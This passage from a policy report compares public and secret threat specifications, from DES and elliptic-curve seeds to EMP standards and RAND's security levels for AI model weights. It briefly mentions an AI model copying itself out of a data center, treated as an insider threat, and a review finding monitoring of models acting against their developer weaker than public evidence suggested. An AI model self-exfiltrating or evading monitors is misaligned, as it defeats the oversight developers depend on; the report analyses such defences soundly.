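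Repeated certification can also add little assurance when evaluations share the same work. The roughly 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK may not have been independent, because evaluators of similar chips may have relied on the same earlier analysis of the software. Vendors who build a card on a certified chip also reuse the chip's results, and ENISA tells laboratories not to repeat the chip's evaluation when they test the card. This saves months of work, but it lets a mistake in the chip's evaluation carry over to many products.

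Defenders of certification can reply that a chip with a known flaw may still be better than one no laboratory has examined. Copying a YubiKey takes physical possession, skill and expensive equipment, so most owners remain far safer with one than with a password alone. Because the grade is public, buyers could also ask the vendor how many of the grade's points depend on keeping the design secret, and when a laboratory last attacked the chip.

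## Threats specified in both public and secret forms

A buyer of a certified chip can look up the attack score it withstands, but not every attack the testing laboratories know. The threats to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, were also partly public and partly secret. Anyone could work out how much computing it would take to try every key. But IBM, which designed the cipher, kept secret a powerful mathematical attack that it had built DES to resist. Outsiders later built a machine to search the keys and rediscovered the attack, so the effects of publishing one threat and concealing the other can be compared.

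### A key length that anyone could check

The National Bureau of Standards, which issued DES, wanted a cipher with a known level of protection, normally expressed as the time or number of operations needed to find the key. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) gives the bureau's requirements. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The bureau could hardly have kept the key length secret, because every manufacturer needed it to build the equipment.

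In his *Foreword* to a book about breaking DES, Diffie (1998) recalled that he thought the proposed DES had too few keys as soon as he saw it in 1975. He and Martin Hellman, a fellow cryptographer at Stanford University, designed a machine that would try every key in about 20 hours, using a million chips that each tested one key per microsecond. According to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993), they estimated that the machine would cost $20 million and that each key it found would cost $5,000.

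| Year | Who made the estimate or machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie, first estimate | $650 million | A week |
| 1976 | Participants in a government workshop | At least $72 million | About 20 hours, with a machine ready in 1990 |
| 1976 | Walter Tuchman of IBM | About $200 million | About a day, with a machine ready in 1981 at the earliest |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | About a day |
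| 1993 | Michael Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, actual machine | Under $250,000 | 56 hours |

Tuchman told a second workshop in September 1976 that he did not believe anyone would build a machine to search for DES keys. Most participants accepted a 56-bit key as adequate for business, though they thought 64 bits would have been better. The debate continued in public for two decades. Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, published a detailed design for a key search machine in *Efficient DES Key Search*. He used only mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the design as a guess about future chips.

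In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to disprove officials' claims that breaking one message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF announced that its machine had tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. The machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys by then, and an average search at that speed would take almost five days.

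Diffie and Hellman's figures were too optimistic. Hellman expected the cost of computing to fall tenfold every five years, which would have brought the price of their $20 million machine below $2,000 by 1998. EFF paid more than a hundred times that for a machine about eleven times slower. Building a single machine on a small budget probably raised its costs, but the original estimate may also have been too low. Diffie and Hellman were still right that the key was too short for a standard that people would use for decades.

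EFF read what level of attack the cipher was designed to withstand and then exceeded it, as advocates of secrecy fear attackers will. However, the designers could easily have raised that level. Adding eight bits to the key would have multiplied the number of keys by 256 and lengthened EFF's average search from five days to more than three years, though a chip manufacturer warned in 1976 that making the chip 10 percent more complex would delay it by about two years. Users who read the estimates could also protect themselves by encrypting their messages three times, as Wiener recommended.

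Publication did not make the government replace DES quickly. The government adopted a successor, with keys of at least 128 bits, only in 2001. By late 1997, companies were selling more than 700 products that used DES, and Diffie predicted that these companies would go on using it because they had invested so much in the equipment.

### The attack that IBM kept secret

DES encrypts a message in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes part of the key into the text, then replaces small groups of bits according to eight substitution tables. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them.

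The reasons came from a method now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. The cipher mixes the same key into both, which leaves their difference unchanged whatever the key is. The tables then change the difference, producing some changes more often than others. The attacker encrypts many such pairs and looks for one whose difference followed the most likely path through the rounds. That pair reveals some bits of the key.

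Coppersmith (1994), a former member of IBM's team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew this method by 1974. The team chose tables in which any given change in the input produced any particular change in the output at most a quarter of the time. It also connected the tables so that an attacker would have to predict the behavior of many at once. The best path found by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who rediscovered the attack, holds for two rounds about once in 234 attempts. Their attack needs such a path to hold for twelve rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, attempts. An attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt roughly that many messages of his choice, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

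The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had discussed publication with IBM. They concluded that disclosing the design criteria would reveal the attack, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries because the attack worked on many other ciphers. The secrecy was not needed to protect DES, whose tables already resisted the attack.

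The silence looked suspicious to outsiders. Tuchman told the 1976 workshop that IBM had inadvertently used classified design principles, and that the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them or the attacks it had tried. IBM had spent 17 person-years on those attacks and found no shortcut. John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES to transfer large sums of money, replied that the tables might hide a trapdoor, a weakness known only to the designers. Diffie asked how a public standard could rest on classified principles.

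One participant from Bell Labs wanted random tables instead. Robert Morris, also from Bell Labs, disagreed. He argued that well-designed tables must be better than random ones, though he too wanted IBM to explain its tables. Biham and Shamir later found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. Random tables would therefore probably have made DES less secure, but their proponents had no way to know this because the design criteria were secret.

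Cleared staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed people in government and industry, studied private papers and wrote a classified report. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES. It also disclosed that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee declined to settle the scientific dispute over how long DES would stay secure, but most of the scientists it consulted expected it to be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

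The critics had therefore been right about the key, and they could support their case with calculations and eventually with a machine. They had been wrong about the tables, but nobody could properly refute their suspicion until Biham, Shamir and others had published the attack. Coppersmith was still writing in 1994 partly to dispel the idea of a trapdoor. When Biham and Shamir asked him whether the published attack was the strongest his team had known, he refused to answer.

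The secret lasted about sixteen years, though Hellman and several colleagues had worked out some of the design criteria from the published tables by November 1976. The secrecy may have helped the NSA read messages that others encrypted with weaker ciphers, but no public record shows how often. It also meant that designers outside the agency repeated old mistakes. For example, an attack that used some of the same ideas broke the first version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s. Its designers doubled the number of rounds, and cryptographers broke that version too. Coppersmith also described a new attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needed less text than the differential one. As far as he could recall, IBM's criteria had not included a stronger rule that would have better protected DES against it.

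### Numbers without an explanation

The NSA supplied another set of unexplained numbers for a public standard the government issued in 2000. The standard lists elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. Each curve came with a 20-byte "seed," and anyone could put the seed through a scrambling function to check that it produced one of the constants in the curve's equation. This check was meant to show that nobody had designed the curve to be weak.

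The check did not rule out that the NSA had tried enormous numbers of seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to break. The agency did not explain where the seeds came from. Suspicion of it was not absurd, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) instead attributed them to an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, dates from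 1:52 a.m. Greenwich time on August 16, 1997.

This makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely. In 2017 two cryptographers had described a way to find a weak curve that would have required a choice among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA had been free to pick any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 2<sup>30</sup>. The NSA left about as many of the generator's valid seeds unpublished as it published, and nobody knows why. Valsorda's limit of 16 allows generously for this.

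Few specialists had been seriously worried, but Valsorda thought the speculation had damaged confidence in sound systems. The missing explanation appears to have protected nothing, unlike the secrecy about differential cryptanalysis. Solinas died in 2023, and the colleague who wrote the code could not remember the details either. An agency that withholds its reasons should at least write them down so that it can release them later.

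### The three parts of an electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear bomb that explodes high above the atmosphere can send an electromagnetic pulse across much of a continent, even if its blast does no damage on the ground. The US military describes the pulse in a classified standard, MIL-STD-2169. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, publishes a civilian version, IEC 61000-2-9. The US Department of Energy published its own benchmarks in January 2021. These documents give waveforms, which show how the strength of the electric field changes over time.

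Engineers divide the pulse into three parts:

- E1 peaks within billionths of a second. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons give off a pulse as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. It can damage electronics directly or through the cables connected to them. The IEC's peak is 50,000 volts per meter.
- E2 follows, lasting up to about a second. It is much weaker and resembles the effects of lightning, so ordinary surge protection can handle it if E1 has not already destroyed that protection.
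- E3 lasts for minutes. The explosion pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and air that it has heated and charged then rises through the field. The resulting changes drive slow currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does, and can overheat large transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse.

Published peak values for E3 differ widely. An older estimate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory is 24 volts per kilometer, the IEC's is 40, and the EMP Commission, which Congress created to study the threat, recommended 85 in 2017. The standard solar storm that US grid operators must plan for has a reference peak of 8 volts per kilometer.

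If the field points along a 100-kilometer line, the three nuclear values would put 2,400, 4,000 or 8,500 volts across it. If the line, its transformers and their ground connections had a total resistance of 5 ohms, the current could reach 480, 800 or 1,700 amperes. A transformer that survives the lowest of these currents might not survive the highest.

### Which pulse should the grid withstand?

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded largely by utilities, used the value of 24 in an early 2017 study of US transformers. It found that only 3 to 14 of them risked damage from overheating, depending on where the bomb exploded. The EMP Commission considered such values too low. It based its figure of 85 on measurements from Soviet nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1962, adjusted for US latitudes.

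EPRI used newer calculations from Los Alamos National Laboratory in its main report, published in 2019. It concluded that E1 and E3 together could black out several states but would not bring down the whole national grid. Former members of the commission objected that the report still underestimated the threat.

One argument for the commission's position is that an enemy chooses the bomb and where to explode it, so a utility can't count on a typical pulse. But the field reaches its peak only in part of the affected area, so a study that applied 85 volts per kilometer everywhere would exaggerate the damage. The two sides also had somewhat different purposes, since the commission was recommending a level to design for and EPRI was estimating what an attack would do to the existing grid.

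Neither side could settle the matter in public by citing MIL-STD-2169. The argument was still better than the one over the secret number of attackers at nuclear plants, because a utility engineer can put 24, 40 and 85 into the same computer model, see which transformers fail and price the extra protection.

### Bullets for police vests and military plates

The US National Institute of Justice publishes the bullets and speeds it uses to test police body armor. A vest at its higher handgun level, for example, must stop a .44 Magnum bullet at about 1,430 feet per second. The military restricts access to the detailed list of rounds its rifle plates must stop.

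Public test threats let a police department compare vests from competing makers, and any ballistics laboratory can repeat the test. After a bullet went through a Pennsylvania officer's vest in 2003, the institute tested used vests containing the fiber Zylon and reported in 2005 that bullets had penetrated 60 of 103. The vests had passed when new, but the fiber had weakened with age. The published test had not detected this problem, but investigators could use its known threat level to measure the decline.

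Military buyers have a better reason for secrecy, because an enemy army can issue its soldiers ammunition designed to defeat a particular plate. A criminal can also use a rifle against a vest made to stop handgun rounds, but he does not need the standard to know that rifles are more powerful. A military specification may not stay secret for long in a war, because an enemy who captures a few plates can shoot at them until he finds a round that goes through.

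### What a public version can hide

Publishing a threat specification is most useful when many private organizations must build the defense. Thousands of companies used DES, and thousands of utilities and police departments must choose equipment. A government could not realistically give all their engineers security clearances, and a secret shared that widely would probably leak.

The benefit is greater when independent testing is cheap. Anyone with a computer can test a cipher, and a laboratory can shoot at a vest for the price of the vest and some ammunition. Testing equipment against E1 requires a special pulse generator, and nobody can test a whole grid against E3, which is one reason the argument between EPRI and the EMP Commission has lasted so long.

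It also matters whether the attacker can adapt to the published number. The IEC's publishing a waveform does not make a bomb's pulse stronger, and a country with only a few bombs can't easily redesign them to exceed it. EFF could adapt to a 56-bit key by building a machine to search through all the possible keys, but nobody could build one that does this for 128-bit keys. The force that attacks a nuclear plant meets none of these conditions, because few operators need the number, realistic tests are expensive, and attackers who knew the number might recruit another member.

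Where some secrecy is justified, a government can publish a simplified version of the threat. The IEC's E1 waveform combines the fast rise and high peak that different explosions could produce, rather than describing a particular bomb, so a manufacturer can design to it without learning a weapon's yield or the height at which it would explode. A public version can also leave out any unusual designs the military has decided to prepare for and what intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons.

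Another method is to publish the protection instead of the threat. MIL-STD-188-125, an unclassified companion to the secret pulse standard, requires shielding that reduces the field by 80 decibels, to one ten-thousandth of its strength, over much of the frequency range. A field of 50,000 volts per meter outside would be 5 inside. A builder can install and measure the shielding without seeing the classified waveform. But the figure, like the required thickness of a wall, may give a clue to the secret threat.

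A public version can also hide a weakness. If the secret threat is much stronger than the published one, a utility may spend heavily on protection that officials know is inadequate. The government could reduce this risk by having cleared reviewers state whether the public version is weaker than the secret one, without saying by how much. For the slow pulse, reviewers could also say which published value is closest to the classified one, though that would reveal more.

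## Published security levels for AI developers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, describes five classes of attacker and matches each to a level of security. This specification is public, and later work has built on it. No government has announced a secret attacker specification for AI developers like the one the US military wrote for the electromagnetic pulse. Developers may adopt, adapt or ignore RAND's levels, so outsiders can't easily find out whether a particular developer has reached a level, though they can easily look up what it means.

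### What a thief could take

Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights can skip the training and run the model for very little, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than most of a developer's other assets. The files are terabytes in size, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers.

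The know-how behind the weights is harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A valuable technique may be short enough to write in a few lines of code or mention at a party. A thief who learns it doesn't get a working model, but he could use it to improve every model he trains afterward if he has the computers and engineers.

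### Five classes of attacker

The published figures for RAND's classes, OC1 to OC5, describe the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
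| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

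Employees don't fit the figures for OC3. A researcher who decides to steal a model has far less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access. RAND put both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the five classes, but RAND claims less for the higher levels. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop criminal syndicates or insiders. At SL4, it can likely stop most standard operations by leading states. At SL5, a developer could only plausibly claim to stop most of those states' top-priority operations.

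RAND doesn't say what share of operations counts as "most," but the share matters a great deal when an attacker can try again. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defense stopped 95 percent of them, a state that made 20 independent attempts on one developer would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against a vector generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5,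 so a developer worried only about criminals could leave them out.

SL1 calls for multifactor authentication and screens that lock when idle. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, even authorized staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them hard. SL4 adds specialized hardware and four independent layers of defense, each of which should hold if the other three fail. SL5 calls for eight layers, armed guards and, for weights not in production use, a network with no outside connection.

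### What RAND published and what it left open

RAND published its classes, attack vectors and measures in full. One security team's misjudgment could harm people far outside its company, so RAND wanted legislators and other outsiders to understand how much protection a given set of measures provides. RAND accepted, however, that developers can't responsibly publish everything they know about their own security.

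*Securing AI Model Weights* described its measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left several details for developers to settle. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

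Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND's public list of attacks includes a few advanced methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence, but RAND warned that the list probably still understates what states can do.

The specification is public, but it tells developers to keep parts of the defense secret. At SL4 they should treat important details of the system protecting the weights as sensitive. At SL3 they should set up "honeypots," such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened, and tell few employees where these are. Anyone who reads the specification therefore knows there may be decoys but not which files are fake. The hackers in the Tularosa study received a similar warning, and those who also faced decoys made the least progress. Many of RAND's experts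 nevertheless considered honeypots ineffective.

Some defenses lose little of their value when an attacker knows about them. At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size. At that rate, a thief using those connections would need 20 years to copy the whole file, even if he knew the exact limit. An alarm triggered by a certain transfer rate loses more, because a thief who knows the rate can stay just below it. A developer can therefore publish the limit more safely than the alarm setting.

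### A standard for the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security staff from AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. According to the project's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably come too late on the current path, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research.

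The project's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. It repeats RAND's figures for OC5 but covers attackers who try to sabotage models or shut them down, as well as those who try to steal them. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, although it has no measures aimed specifically at such models.

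The draft focuses on work that developers must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design. Systems that handle the weights sit in "enclaves," each within a single building. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect any link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Nobody may be alone in the most sensitive areas, which normally have no windows.

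Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as an addition to a US government catalogue of security controls that contains many blanks. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, and the draft leaves each developer to decide which ones. The draft specifies the attacker's size but leaves parts of the defense blank, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency's model design basis threat (DBT) leaves the size of the attacking group blank.

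The draft also lists open questions, including whether private companies can vet employees well enough to keep out foreign agents, whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against the most capable states, and whether a developer's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings. The limits on outgoing data are also not yet set.

The SL5 Task Force acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5, so this list describes problems in a design more than gaps in a working defense. An attacker could still read it as a list of weak points, and it would be more dangerous if it described a particular data center in operation. Publishing it now lets outsiders suggest solutions before developers start building.

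### Levels for know-how

RAND published Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security levels for know-how on July 20, 2026. These insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker but cover 44 attack vectors. Six of the vectors are new, and several work because people can carry ideas in their heads. An attacker might read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw a researcher into conversation at a conference, or question a former employee.

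The main defense is to limit how many people know everything. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 uses encryption to separate them. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers would face travel restrictions and might live on site.

These rules could slow the work they protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely agreed that stopping the strongest attackers requires strict measures and that these measures would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting the know-how was worth the disruption.

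RAND lets each developer choose which security level to apply to each asset, so a developer may reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how only at the second. If that developer advertised itself simply as "level 4", it would mislead its customers.

### How the AI levels differ from the nuclear specification

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the number of attackers secret and expects plants to stop them. RAND publishes its numbers, but no AI developer has to meet them. The public therefore knows more about the attacker specified for AI developers than about the one specified for nuclear plants, but less about whether the developers are prepared. Yearly totals of mock attacks at nuclear plants are public, while no comparable figures are regularly published for AI developers.

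One extra attacker also matters less to an AI developer than to a plant. Guards who can stop eight attackers may fail to stop a ninth, but RAND's ten people are a rough measure of effort, and an eleventh hacker wouldn't defeat a developer at SL3 unless he found a weakness the other ten had missed. The next class of attacker has ten times as many people and ten times the budget, so a criminal group that reads the specification can't easily reach that class.

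A leading state already has those people and has already paid for much of its equipment and many of its methods, so one more operation costs it far less than the published budgets. As in the earlier example of an attacker who pays for each unit of force, keeping the security level secret doesn't stop an attacker who can buy force cheaply enough.

### Which attackers developers leave out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. ASL-3 security was meant to stop attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically target Anthropic.

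Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before the company first activated ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4. It widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security need not withstand. Anthropic explained that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," and now excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. The company called this a minor revision.

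Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. They also complained that the new wording was unclear. "Sophisticated" insiders included people with continuing access to systems that process the weights, whatever their skills, but outsiders didn't know how many people had such access. One critic first thought the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people but later concluded that it might cover 2,000 to 3,000. Readers also disagreed about whether it included staff at the cloud companies whose data centers hold the weights.

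Under RAND's public definitions, OC3 includes a senior researcher who decides to steal, and SL3 is supposed to stop that person. After May 2025, ASL-3 no longer required protection against such a person, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. Anthropic's actual protections may have been stronger than the standard required. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described limits on how fast data could leave its systems and committed the company to further work against more sophisticated insiders.

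Anthropic has since reorganized the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and puts its notes on the ASLs in an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this structure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company concluded that ASL-3 had been feasible overall and said it had been improving its safeguards since May 2025. To learn which attackers Anthropic can currently stop, readers now depend more on its Risk Reports and less on a fixed standard.

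Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Under RAND's published definitions, SL2 is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate or an employee, let alone a state. Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the industry, however, and said that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

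The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was less specific about attackers. It set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and listed the kinds of security controls a model at High would need, such as strict access management and independent audits. It did not tie those controls to RAND's classes or name the attackers they should stop. OpenAI therefore did not disclose any attackers it had excluded from its defenses, but customers could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI expected to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

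### What a spy learns from a public exclusion

A state intelligence service that read Anthropic's policy in 2025 would have seen that the company did not promise to stop it. This was unlikely to surprise the service, because RAND had already written that nobody could reach SL5. The service also knows its own abilities better than RAND does, and it can probe a developer's network itself.

It may have gained a more practical advantage from knowing roughly how strong the defense was. States keep stocks of "zero-days," software flaws unknown to the maker, and each use risks revealing one. A service that expects a moderate defense can try ordinary methods first and save its best zero-days for harder targets. If the level were secret, the service might use more of them or delay the operation.

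The exclusion of insiders was more specific, because it identified people as a way in. It might have been most useful to a criminal group, which can't afford a stock of zero-days but could bribe an employee. But RAND's public list already included bribery, and the group would still have to find someone with access who was willing to help. The names of such people would help the group most, and the policy didn't give them.

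A customer planning to store sensitive data or a modified model with a developer could see that the standard didn't cover attacks by states. Legislators could see that private companies were leaving defense against the most capable attackers to someone else, much as nuclear plants leave defense against enemies of the United States to the government. They could then ask who, if anyone, had taken responsibility for that defense.

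Publicly excluding a group of attackers from a security standard is useful only if readers can tell who is in the group. Anthropic could have said whether it counted dozens or thousands of people as "sophisticated insiders" without naming them or describing their access. A spy would have learned little from the rough number, and critics would not have had to guess it.

### What the law makes developers publish

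Three sets of rules now govern how much developers disclose. They mostly leave the defended level to the developer.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must define a "security goal" stating which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded they are. Signatories give their full safety framework to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

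California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the framework itself, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

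SB 53 would also have affected a change like the one Anthropic made in May 2025. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. This ban makes a published level somewhat more believable, since a developer with weak security risks a fine if it falsely claims to follow a demanding framework. The law doesn't stop a developer from writing an undemanding framework and following it.

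New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks from January 1, 2027, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy, but let the state's attorney general see a nearly complete copy on request. Lawmakers later amended the bill to follow California's law closely, and developers may still withhold trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security.

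A developer could satisfy the California law by describing its practices in a framework and calling its protection "industry-leading". The European code's requirement is more useful because developers must specify whom they intend to stop, but the public may see only a summary. Combining that requirement with California's publication rule would tell outsiders more, and developers could still redact the details of the defense.

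### A reviewer who can read the withheld text

Redaction matters less if an independent reviewer reads the full text. Anthropic's current policy has sections on redacting its Risk Reports, choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of these reports in October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concerned the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes and did not address model theft.

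Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an employee who tried to copy the model weights, but its full report describes several tests in which someone copied large files without setting off an alarm. The developer removes these tests from the public version because they would show a thief how to avoid detection.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR judged the company's monitoring of its models to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

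The reviewer could announce this conclusion without publishing the examples. As with any cleared review, readers would have to trust the reviewer on how much the examples mattered, but they would know whether the secret evidence makes the developer's stated level look too high, too low or about right.

### Options for a future regime

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They then outlined four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their judgments, since nobody has tried these approaches on AI developers.

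| Approach | Who takes part | How others check security | Security achieved | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business | Outside assessors and regular scans | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Outside audits and a public register | Medium to low | Low |
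| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No formal system | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues found that the existing systems worked less well when leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement was weak. Publishing the security levels provides only part of the requirements. The choice among the four approaches doesn't determine how much to keep secret, because a government could enforce either a public standard or a classified one.

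The simplest choice is to keep the levels public, as they are now. Chip designers, data center builders and developers in many countries can then all work from the same document. This matters most at SL5, where Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in chips take years to develop, so manufacturers need the requirements early. Customers can also use the levels to compare developers, and researchers can point out attacks the levels miss. But public levels can't include what intelligence agencies know about attacks that have never become public, and foreign agencies can study every measure that is included.

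A classified government specification could use that intelligence to name the methods a particular state is using against AI developers, and to raise the level when those methods improve. It would work best if only a few companies needed it and their key staff could get clearances. But developers employ many foreign citizens and have offices abroad, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out equivalent vetting for them. Customers and foreign regulators could not read the specification. The industry could privately press for the specification to assume a weaker attacker, and outsiders might learn of it only if an auditor with clearance compared the drafts, as happened with the nuclear DBT.

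The third possibility is to publish the levels and the overall test results but keep the details of the tests secret. Common Criteria certificates work roughly this way. A public register might show that a developer had passed a test at SL3 on a given date, while only the developer, the testers and the regulator saw which weaknesses the testers had found. Announcing a failure would tell attackers that the developer was vulnerable, so the regulator might give the developer a fixed period to make repairs before the announcement. Without a deadline, the developer could keep a failure hidden indefinitely.

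A pass would mean little unless the public also knew how hard the testers had tried. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, an employee's login details, and access to the system's design and code. A developer could publish the team's size, budget, time and access without revealing what the team found. A test by ten experts over three months would be good evidence about OC3 attackers but weak evidence about OC5 attackers. Someone other than the developer should choose, or at least approve, the testers, for the same reason that nuclear plants should not design their own mock attacks unsupervised.

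A government could add a small classified supplement to either of the public options. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share intelligence with developers and give them access to its penetration testers and vetting programs, even if it adopts no binding rules. Officials who learned of a new attack method could brief a few cleared employees at each company. If the method defeated a measure in the public standard, they could also announce that developers should no longer rely on that measure, without revealing the method.
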